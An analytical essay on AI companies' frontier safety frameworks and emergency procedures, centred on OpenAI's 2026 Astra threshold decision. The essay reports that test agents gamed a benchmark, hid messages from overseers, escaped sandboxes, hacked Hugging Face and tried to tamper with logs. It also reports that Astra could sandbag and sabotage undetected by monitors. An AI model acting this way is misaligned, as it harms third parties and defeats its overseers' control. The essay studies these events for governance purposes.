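Meta's 2025 framework gave unusually direct instructions. If a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes it described, and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. If the model only made such a catastrophe significantly easier, Meta would not release it. The threshold for stopping development was high, because a model that made an attack much cheaper would not "uniquely enable" it if attackers could carry it out without the model.

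In its August 2025 framework, xAI took nearly the opposite approach and set numerical targets. For example, it aimed for a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to lie on fewer than half of the questions in one honesty test. Such targets are easy to check, but a model can meet both and still be dangerous if someone gets past its refusals or if it gains an ability that neither test covers. xAI also intended to assign each main area of risk to a named person responsible for reducing it, and planned for shutting down a system temporarily in an emergency.

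### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They used 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs the whole process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

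For the decision itself, graders looked for a named owner for every important risk, defined rules for deciding whether to proceed, and a procedure for escalating an incident. Anthropic's current policy would only partly meet these criteria. One officer is responsible for the policy as a whole, but sabotage, weapons and automated research have no separate owners. The rules on whether to proceed mostly cover who must approve a report and what it must discuss, and they don't define which findings should lead to a refusal.

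SaferAI found three gaps at almost every company: no numerical limit on acceptable risk, no specified level of ability at which development would pause, and no systematic search for dangers that nobody had yet identified. METR surveyed the same number of policies and found conditions for halting development in eight of them. This is consistent with the second gap because METR recorded which of nine common elements each policy contained, including security, thresholds, the timing of tests and accountability. A promise to halt development until safeguards are adequate counts as a condition for halting, even though it doesn't tell a decision-maker which test result should bring the halt.

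The grades have limits too. They cover the frameworks as they stood in 2025, so Anthropic's score does not apply to the policy it rewrote in February 2026. SaferAI also graded documents rather than conduct, and surgical records show how far the two can differ. Finally, it is debatable whether a company should state an acceptable probability of catastrophe when nobody knows how to estimate one, because a precise number based on guesses could give decision-makers false confidence.

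### Is vague wording justified?

Companies defend loose wording by saying that the science is unsettled. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It found lists of required controls too rigid for future models, and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* identifies flexibility as the policy's basic design principle.

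Anthropic's experience gives this defence some support. Its first policy required it to repeat its tests every three months, and it found that teams were testing often at the expense of testing well. It once finished three days late because staff were improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. It also replaced some tasks named in the policy with better ones, although the old text could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. In both cases, strict compliance would have produced worse evidence. The automated research threshold has been even harder to write. Anthropic revised it in April and July 2026, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

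So companies have good reasons to leave open which test to use and exactly how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. But the frameworks also leave open many decisions that don't depend on the science. A company does not need to understand how a model acquired an ability in order to name a deputy, settle whose decision stands when two executives disagree, or limit access for 72 hours after an unexplained result. The simulator trials and disaster inquiries suggested that making these choices beforehand helps most when nobody yet understands the problem.

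Anthropic's reporting deadlines show that it can write precise rules. OpenAI's order to halt development at Critical shows that a rule can give a firm instruction even when its threshold is uncertain. The company has to judge whether the threshold has been reached, but once it has, everyone knows what should happen next.

A vague rule might still work better than a precise one if the people applying it are careful and well informed. They could respond to a danger that wasn't on any list and wouldn't have to follow an instruction that made things worse. This is a strong argument for letting executives add restrictions freely, but a much weaker one for letting them continue without restrictions while they decide, since a temporary limit is easy to lift.

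Anthropic plans to have a further policy, on the pace of development itself, ready by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In its October 19 roadmap, the company accepts that rules for individual dangerous models may not be enough when research speeds up. The new policy will fill the largest gap in the current one if it sets out how long the company will wait after a capability jump and who can shorten that wait.

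## Emergency plans and rehearsals for AI companies

An emergency plan covers what the staff on duty should do in the first few hours after they discover a capability jump, including whom to wake, what to switch off and whom to tell. Frontier safety frameworks mostly set out the conditions a company must meet before it goes ahead. A policy on the pace of development could set how many weeks Anthropic waits after a jump, but it would not cover those first hours.

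### Choices between carrying on and shutting down

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) considers what a company should do if a model turns out to be dangerous after release. Very little public work on the question existed at the time, so the paper borrows from cybersecurity, where organisations have long planned for break-ins.

They expected such surprises for two reasons. Tests before release can miss a danger, for example one that arises only when the model interacts with other systems. A released model's capabilities can also jump suddenly without retraining, because users connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. These gains can come much faster than a new base model, which takes months to develop.

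O'Brien and colleagues sorted the possible responses into five groups. They wrote about released models, but companies now use new models heavily before release, so the last column of this table shows how each response might work inside a company.

| What the company restricts | Example for customers | Possible version for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups | Limit the model to a small, named team |
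| Frequency of use | Cap the number of outputs per hour | Cap the number of agents running at once |
| Features | Filter outputs, or reduce how much text the model can take in | Disconnect the model from the internet |
| Purposes | Ban high-stakes applications | Stop using the model to build its successor |
| Everything | Withdraw the model from the market, or destroy it | Stop every running copy |

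A company can combine these measures according to the danger. Filters suit a model that might reveal the design of a biological weapon, while a cap on outputs limits the scale of a disinformation campaign. Steps short of a shutdown should also make it easier to act on weak evidence. An executive who would refuse to shut a model down over one strange test result might agree to cap its use until the next day.

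O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the approach with an imaginary company that raises the number of prompts customers can send per hour. Agents built on its model, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, can now keep working, and startups sell them widely. Journalists then discover that political groups are using the agents to destabilise a small country's government. Other agents, whose controllers nobody can identify, are stealing trade secrets about American computer chips.

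The company's security team sees the news and alerts the chief information security officer. The team already has a plan for users who extend a model's abilities in dangerous ways. It restores the hourly limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services, and tells its other customers, government agencies and industry partners what it has done. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers.

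In this example the jump came from a change to a usage limit, which few people would think of as a new capability. A framework that requires tests only before a major release might have missed it. Without its list of approved customers, the company would have had to choose between leaving the agents running and cutting off an ambulance service. But the case is fictional and gives the company a plan that fits the problem. The company also learned of the harm from journalists, so even a quick response came late.

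O'Brien and colleagues recommend that, before any incident, companies decide what will trigger a restriction on access and who may order it, and help customers arrange a fallback. They also recommend that contracts state that the developer may restrict access, since an executive might otherwise hesitate for fear of a lawsuit. The clause would not prevent lost revenue or keep customers from leaving for a rival, and O'Brien and colleagues expect both to discourage companies from restricting access.

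All five responses depend on the company controlling access to the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer can do little to enforce restrictions. The same is largely true if someone steals the weights of a closed model.

### Phases borrowed from disaster law

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of a disaster into four phases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest measures for AI in each:

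- For prevention and preparedness, companies link safeguards to capability thresholds, share information about threats and set up a channel for contacting the government.
- For monitoring and early warning, they test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, while companies that rent out computing power look for AI systems copying themselves.
- For response and rescue, they fix the fault as far as they can, suspend or restrict the dangerous model for both the public and staff, and report the incident.
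- For recovery and reconstruction, they investigate what went wrong, revise their policies and rehearse with simulations of past incidents and near misses.

The core of a frontier safety framework fits the first two phases. Thresholds and safeguards help prevent an emergency, and regular tests help detect one. Zhang and colleagues also give these phases the most attention, saying they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. Their advice on the response phase is short and does not cover who should order a restriction or how quickly. They do usefully suggest vetting outside experts beforehand so that a company can call on them in a crisis. Otherwise, a company might spend much of the available time during a sudden jump deciding whom it could trust with the details.

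Companies and governments have restricted AI systems quickly before. Google paused its Gemini model's generation of images of people in February 2024 after a problem with the results. In early 2026, Chinese regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at government agencies and state-owned companies. China's computer emergency team had warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Both cases were minor compared with the catastrophes that frameworks cover. The regulators could tell state bodies to stop using OpenClaw, but they could not recall copies that other people had downloaded.

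Before staff can respond, they have to agree that there is an emergency. A Chinese standards committee issued guidelines in September 2025 that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. A fixed scale like this could shorten arguments about how serious a problem is. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* observes that AI companies' frameworks lack a consistent approach to escalation, and finds no clear threshold at which a loss of control, meaning an AI system acting beyond human direction, should start an emergency response. A company without such a threshold would depend on someone's judgement, as the federal government depended on Michael Chertoff's before Hurricane Katrina.

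Laws and codes do set deadlines for reporting incidents. Zhang and colleagues list these:

| Rule | Type of incident | Time allowed for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
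| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Five days |

These deadlines are much shorter than the reporting periods in Anthropic's policy, but they only cover informing the authorities, so a company could report within a day and leave the model running. A surprising test result might not count as an incident if it has not yet hurt or endangered anyone. Deadlines could still speed up the response indirectly, because somebody has to establish the facts before reporting them. The EU code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make a company's lawyers less inclined to delay it.

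### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

When companies signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, they promised explicit processes for what they would do if a model's risks reached their thresholds. Eighteen months later, they had published little about how they would contain a model that was already causing trouble. The Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) found no public control plan at several companies. One company told the institute in a survey that it had emergency measures, but it had not published a formal plan. A company may have a good plan that it keeps secret, and some details should stay secret for security reasons. But publishing who can order a halt, and how soon after an alert they must do so, would reveal little to an attacker.

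OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which divides the handling of critical safety incidents into detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, and finally external reporting. The company has also built a system for halting models on its research computers.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including evaluations, data processing and training runs where agents attempt tasks. When staff decide to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself.

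The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem, report it and reach someone with authority, which could take far longer. The billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August 2026 average about 370 a second. At that rate, a company's agents would make about 13,000 decisions during a 35-second halt. If staff first spent six hours finding an executive and agreeing to stop, the agents would make about 8 million more. Nearly all of these would be harmless, but the comparison shows that a company could save the most time by speeding up the steps before the halt.

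Automating the decision to stop can save time. OpenAI trains models in an environment without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. This trigger suits automation because the condition is simple and should never occur in normal work. An unexpected gain in ability is harder to define, so a company might automate only a temporary cap on the model's use and let people decide whether to lift it.

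Automatic triggers depend on good monitoring. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues warned that developers might collect more data than they could handle, and that alert systems would have to avoid both missing dangers and raising false alarms. Anthropic staff already read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that the company's review system flags. If every flag stopped a job, staff would soon demand a way to bypass the system, so an automatic halt needs a much narrower condition than an alert for human review.

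Control Room's response to its own failure is also worth copying. If the system goes down, the models stop, whereas under most frameworks they keep running while executives decide whether a threshold applies. A fault in Control Room could therefore interrupt a great deal of research, but this also gives research teams a reason to help keep the system reliable.

The system covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure, so halting a model that millions of customers use would require other controls. A halt also can't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending a message or changing a file on someone else's computer. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that members of the US Congress have proposed requiring a kill switch on advanced AI, and that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems. It is much easier for a company to stop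 jobs on its own computers.

Companies also need a plan for restarting paused work. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one before letting them resume. Reviewing each run separately takes more work than lifting the whole pause, but it keeps the urgency of one project from determining when and how the others restart.

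### What companies rehearse

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imaginary emergency while an organiser feeds them new information. It costs little, and it can show that two people each expect the other to make a decision. Zhang and colleagues recommend that AI companies, government agencies and the companies that supply computing power hold such exercises regularly, partly so that staff remember the procedures.

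Curi reports that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately worked through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin with a group of agents escaping from a company's internal test environment, or with someone misusing a model that is already public. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

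However, much of this planning concerns politics. The executives expect that the public will turn against AI and that Democrats in Congress will try to shut it down. According to Curi, the work includes testing worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow. That may be sensible preparation for the weeks after a disaster, but it would not help a security team respond while one is happening.

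An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios. The spokesperson did not say who takes part, whether the exercises have exposed any problems, or whether anyone has carried out the steps of a plan. Carrying out the steps would help to distinguish a plan from one of Clarke's fantasy documents. Anthropic declined to comment.

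A discussion exercise doesn't test whether executives can reach the people they need, because those people are already in the room. A company could make its exercises as varied as the better of the two Delft training courses by leaving some test results ambiguous and sometimes making the chief executive unavailable.

A company with a system like Control Room could go further and run an unannounced drill on a real but unimportant research job. A tester would receive a worrying result and have to get the job stopped. Observers would record when the tester raised the alarm, when someone with authority answered and when that person ordered the job stopped, and could also note whether anyone argued for waiting. The company would learn more from the time this took, say four hours, than from another written assurance, and it could publish that time without revealing anything about its models.

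Staff will take part honestly only if they don't expect punishment for mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recommend the blameless postmortem, an investigation that looks for failures without assigning fault, because the people closest to an incident usually know the most about it. Testers who raise false alarms should have the same protection, since stopping a harmless job wastes only a few hours of computing.

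## OpenAI's Astra model: the top threshold reached in August 2026

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it gave safety drills a lower priority and began continually attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. On the night of August 6, 2026, it had to use the framework's highest threshold, Critical, for the first time when it concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. It released Astra four weeks later with the most dangerous functions restricted.

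The Astra case is the closest thing so far to a real test of a frontier framework under time pressure. It is an imperfect test because less than a month earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped from an evaluation and broken into another company's systems.

### Four warnings between May and July

OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models can hack. The models work as agents inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Staff switch off many of the safeguards that protect customers to see a model's full ability. This follows the framework, which calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses.

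No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents stuck on them began to look for ways to cheat, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They left one another messages on a shared software server, which they also used to get onto the internet. They guessed that the answers might be at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its systems between July 11 and 13. They ran commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Others ran, with reduced safeguards, on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

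OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes several earlier occasions when staff noticed something wrong:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did | Days until OpenAI blocked the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know of it | About 55 |
| June 27 | Agents probing the internal network during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | 23 |
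| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of the software server | Took the server offline, closed the known routes and restarted cyber tests on July 7 | 15 |
| July 19 | Unusual use of the server's credentials | Began stopping the tests, and blocked ExploitGym the next day | 1 |

The June 27 advice is the most instructive of these decisions. The responders had correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and seen that agents were using the server as a message board. A hacking test was under way, so signs of hacking probably looked normal. The crew of the *Stark* made a similar mistake when they watched an aircraft they expected to fly past.

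On July 5 the responders treated the problem as a security fault and fixed it, but did not ask why the agents were cooperating. The agents were back on the internet by July 8. They could no longer leave messages in files, so they wrote them in directory names instead, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

The framework gave these people little guidance. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High for cyber ability, the level below Critical. At High, the framework requires isolated workloads and round-the-clock staff to answer alerts, and OpenAI had both. The framework also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, but only for "large-scale internal deployment", and it leaves open whether a test counts as deployment. It also leaves open whether on-call staff have the authority to stop a run, since it covers only final decisions by the chief executive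 or a delegate.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of trouble. They covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system it was using by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation.

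Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody was monitoring the research model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Frameworks that match safeguards to measured ability generally face this problem, because a company must decide how securely to test a model before it knows how capable the model is. The company has to rely on a forecast, and it is safest to assume that the new model will be considerably more capable than the last one.

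### July 20: pauses that no threshold required

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's July 19 alert concerned its own servers, and staff connected the two events on July 20, nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on July 21.

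The company then shut down far more than the one test. By July 23, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was off, and on July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. But on July 29, staff found another copy from the same family still running. A company that wants to stop a model quickly therefore needs a reliable list of where its copies are.

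OpenAI also paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its September 1 post places the two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, but neither that post nor its August 18 update gives the dates. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

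The executives improvised these pauses, which went beyond what the framework required. No model had officially reached Critical, and at High only release has to wait. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework requires it to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but not to stop anything.

OpenAI seems to have made little use of the framework's fast track for urgent risks in the most urgent days of the incident. Its disclosure of the incident does not mention the fast track (OpenAI, 2026). The company was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls, but in a July 28 update, it said it planned to review the incident under the framework with that committee and the Safety Advisory Group after finishing its own investigation.

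There is also a good argument that the Critical threshold should have come into play in July. A model meets one half of the definition if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Agents trying to pass a test had found previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems and combined them into a working attack that no person directed. OpenAI might reply that Hugging Face's systems were not hardened in the relevant sense, or that the agents succeeded only by pooling their discoveries. Those replies could justify declining to call the research model Critical, but they are much weaker reasons for concluding that it was not.

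On July 19, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's own server, using material that earlier agents had left behind. That model came from the same family as Astra, but OpenAI had trained it differently in the later stages. OpenAI therefore had some evidence about a model closely related to Astra 18 days before it reached its conclusion about Astra.

### August 6 and 7: "cannot rule out"

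The August 6 conclusion rested on a few days of internal tests and expert opinions. The next day, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability and listed the steps it was taking.

| Decision | What the framework provided | What OpenAI did | How far the text settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is doubt enough to act on? | Extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical | Acted before it had confirmed the result | Mostly settled |
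| What has to stop? | Further development, until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Open to interpretation |
| What is the Critical standard? | No definition, and detailed examples only for High | Chose isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger protection of the weights, and monitoring of all agentic use | Improvised |
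| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, normally advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Announced a conclusion without naming who reached it | Settled |
| Must the public know? | Disclosures for major releases | Announced the finding within a day | Improvised |

OpenAI read its framework cautiously and acted at least as early as the text required. The framework's table of thresholds applies to models that have reached Critical. A separate passage covers models that are only forecast to reach it, and calls for "extreme caution" without specifying what that involves.

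OpenAI sorted the work job by job and let whatever met the new controls continue. This was less than the plainest reading of "halt further development" would require, which is to stop all work on improving the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a plan to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, and to scale up testing before any release.

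Whether this complied with the framework depends on which of its two conditions applies. Under the table of thresholds, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, which it could do by writing a document. The main text requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which only working safeguards can do. On August 7 OpenAI had a list of controls and was still putting them in place, so it had arguably met the weaker condition. By pausing only the jobs that fell short, it came close to applying the stronger condition to each job separately.

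Sorting the work was practical because staff needed to keep running Astra to learn how dangerous it was and whether the safeguards held. But OpenAI, which decided which jobs qualified, also employed the people who wanted the work to continue. It did not publish how many jobs it stopped on August 7, or what share of Astra's development they made up.

OpenAI could have set the missing standard for the Critical threshold earlier. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that threshold. It had not done so by August 2026, and began rewriting the framework only once it had a model that might qualify. According to Constantin, in July OpenAI had also dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework and might have written the standard. The company described the move as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market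 listing.

### August 18: the price of carrying on

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described in more detail what had stopped. The two-week halt was over, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety and alignment work going first. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, told reporters that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

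The most useful result of these weeks was a time limit for deciding whether to pause work. Monitors now examine what agents do and think during training and tests, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of them detecting something worrying. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

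The new rule reverses the default that failed in June. On June 27 the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it unless they had a sufficient reason to continue, and an explanation such as "this is a hacking test" would not have been enough if the agents had left the sandbox. The rule also sets a deadline for stopping, which the framework lacks.

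The monitoring applies to all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. On August 7, OpenAI extended it to all use of Astra with tools, including ordinary work by staff.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, so a group of agents that needs 1,000 chips would need about 200 more. The figure covers only the work under monitoring, not the company's whole computing budget, though Constantin called it a fifth of the machine. It varies widely between jobs and excludes the research time lost to the pauses, which OpenAI called a "great cost" but did not quantify.

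OpenAI was much less exact about when the largest run could restart. It wanted more evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended and that the safeguards worked, but it did not publish how much evidence would be enough. The engineers at the Macondo well agreed before closing the cap which pressure readings would make them reopen it, so everyone knew the criteria in advance. OpenAI may have had a similar internal test for its training run, but outsiders could not hold it to a test it had not published.

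OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But the measures are hard to separate from the break-in because, by its own account, OpenAI began defining stronger security requirements in the weeks after the incident, then applied the strictest of them to Astra when the model's results arrived.

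### August 26: what outsiders could check

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI, but there are some outside checks on the July incident. Hugging Face discovered and announced the break-in itself, and its records matched OpenAI's on which credentials the agents had taken. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, though CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

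The most independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. It drew on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, and stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in their report.

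Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They spent the following days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat, partly by attempting to tamper with logs.

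Given the four-hour finding, even a daily review of the test, which would be frequent by the standards of any frontier framework, might have come after the agents had worked out how to cheat. It could still have come well before they broke into Hugging Face on July 11, since they began on July 7 or 8.

However, the investigators had little chance to judge the company's decisions. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary published a day later, that OpenAI defined the main period in scope as July 7 to 13. That period begins after the on-call advice of June 27 and the response of July 5, and ends before the company noticed the break-in. Wijk and colleagues also state that OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were out of scope. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did, but it can't confirm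 who at OpenAI knew what, or whether the pauses were as broad as the company claimed.

OpenAI's own report is candid in places. OpenAI discloses the advice not to stop the run, which outsiders would not otherwise have known about, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It attributes the failure partly to poor escalation and promises clearer rules on when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI could have written these rules in 2025, and the person on call on June 27 could then have used them.

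### September 1: Critical and safe enough on the same day

OpenAI spent most of August testing whether its suspicion was right. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke through the protections of a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system.

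OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on September 1, 26 days after deciding that it could not rule this out. The delay is a strong argument for acting before a designation is confirmed. The wording of the threshold allows OpenAI to wait for confirmation, but if it had, its staff could have spent those 26 days running a Critical model under the old controls.

The formal designation did not halt any work. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for it to be released. OpenAI had already restarted the large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on August 28, two days after writing that its largest run was still on hold while it gathered evidence. By the time the framework's requirement to halt development unambiguously applied, the company considered the conditions for lifting it already met.

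That sequence is consistent with the text, but a critic could still find it too convenient. A company that judges its own compliance could delay a designation until its safeguards are ready, and so never have to halt work. Nothing in the published record shows that OpenAI did this, and its early announcement is evidence against it. But a less careful company could do it without breaking the same rules.

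### September 3: a restricted release

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, four weeks after its first conclusion and two days after the designation. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, users could initially ask it for defensive help, such as reviewing code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked advanced functions such as writing exploits. OpenAI would give the advanced functions to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

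The framework had prepared OpenAI fairly well for this step. It lists three ways to argue that a model is safe from malicious users: the model withstands attempts to misuse it, monitoring catches those who succeed, or only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI used all three. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model, so the release also depended on filters, monitoring and limits on access.

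OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex might have to review a flagged action, while the same task would stop for developers who connect to the model directly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an internal check that did not exist in July. A new Astra model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and its use is then restricted for a period before it becomes widely available as a coding agent. This covers much of the internal period that frameworks tend to leave out, although training and testing still come first.

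The evidence on Astra's alignment is encouraging but limited. OpenAI built a test, based on the July incident, that gives a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that passing such tests does not prove the model is reliable elsewhere.

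Much of the response depended on monitoring, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and could sometimes carry out certain kinds of sabotage unnoticed.

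The framework already addressed this problem, suggesting that when a model at High or Critical can undermine its safeguards, the argument for those safeguards should hold up despite that ability. OpenAI responded that Astra evaded the monitors mainly when told to, that the risk might largely be confined to tasks needing little reasoning, and that Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor overall. This is a reasonable argument about how Astra is likely to behave, but a weaker one about what would happen if the alignment training had failed, which is the case monitoring is for.

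### Did the framework work, or was it too late?

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, raised both possibilities on the day of the first announcement.

On the favourable reading, the framework worked as intended. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023, long before any model came near the threshold. When a model did, staff recognised it within days, the company paused work it would rather have continued, and customers got a restricted product four weeks later. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". OpenAI had also tightened its controls in June 2025, when its models approached the High threshold for biology.

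On the unfavourable reading, the important failure happened before the threshold applied. Constantin counts at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks. The framework did not prevent them, lead anyone to stop the test on June 27, or require the pauses that followed. When the threshold did apply, OpenAI was already slowing down for reasons unrelated to Astra's score.

On August 7, OpenAI made several changes that were not already under way. It extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, applied its strictest security rules to the model, paused the jobs that did not meet them and publicly committed to further testing before release. The threshold is the most plausible cause of these changes. The break-in contributed at least as much as the threshold to the isolation methods, the wider monitoring and the longest pauses in training.

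The break-in probably also made the framework easier to follow. Executives who had just apologised to another company had a strong reason to be careful, and engineers had been strengthening the research systems for more than two weeks when the Astra results arrived. If the same results had come in early June, the framework would have required OpenAI to halt development without setting a standard for resuming it, and there would have been no recent disaster to make a four-week delay seem minor.

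## Threshold decisions at Anthropic and other companies, 2025 to 2026

The Astra results and the Hugging Face break-in came so close together that it is hard to separate the influence of OpenAI's framework from the shock of the break-in. Anthropic's main safety decisions span eighteen months, so each is easier to compare with the policy in force at the time, and only the first followed directly from a written rule.

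| Date | Anthropic's decision | Part the written policy played |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards | Required it, because staff could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold |
| April 2026 | Give Mythos Preview only to selected partners | None of the thresholds covered cyberattacks |
| Summer 2026 | Pause cyber tests and some reinforcement learning | No rule called for a pause |
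| November 10, 2026 | Declare that it had met the automated research threshold | Defined the threshold, but required no immediate restriction |
| November 30, 2026 | Announce a delay to pretraining of at least six weeks | The announcement cited no threshold |

### Claude Opus 4: acting on doubt

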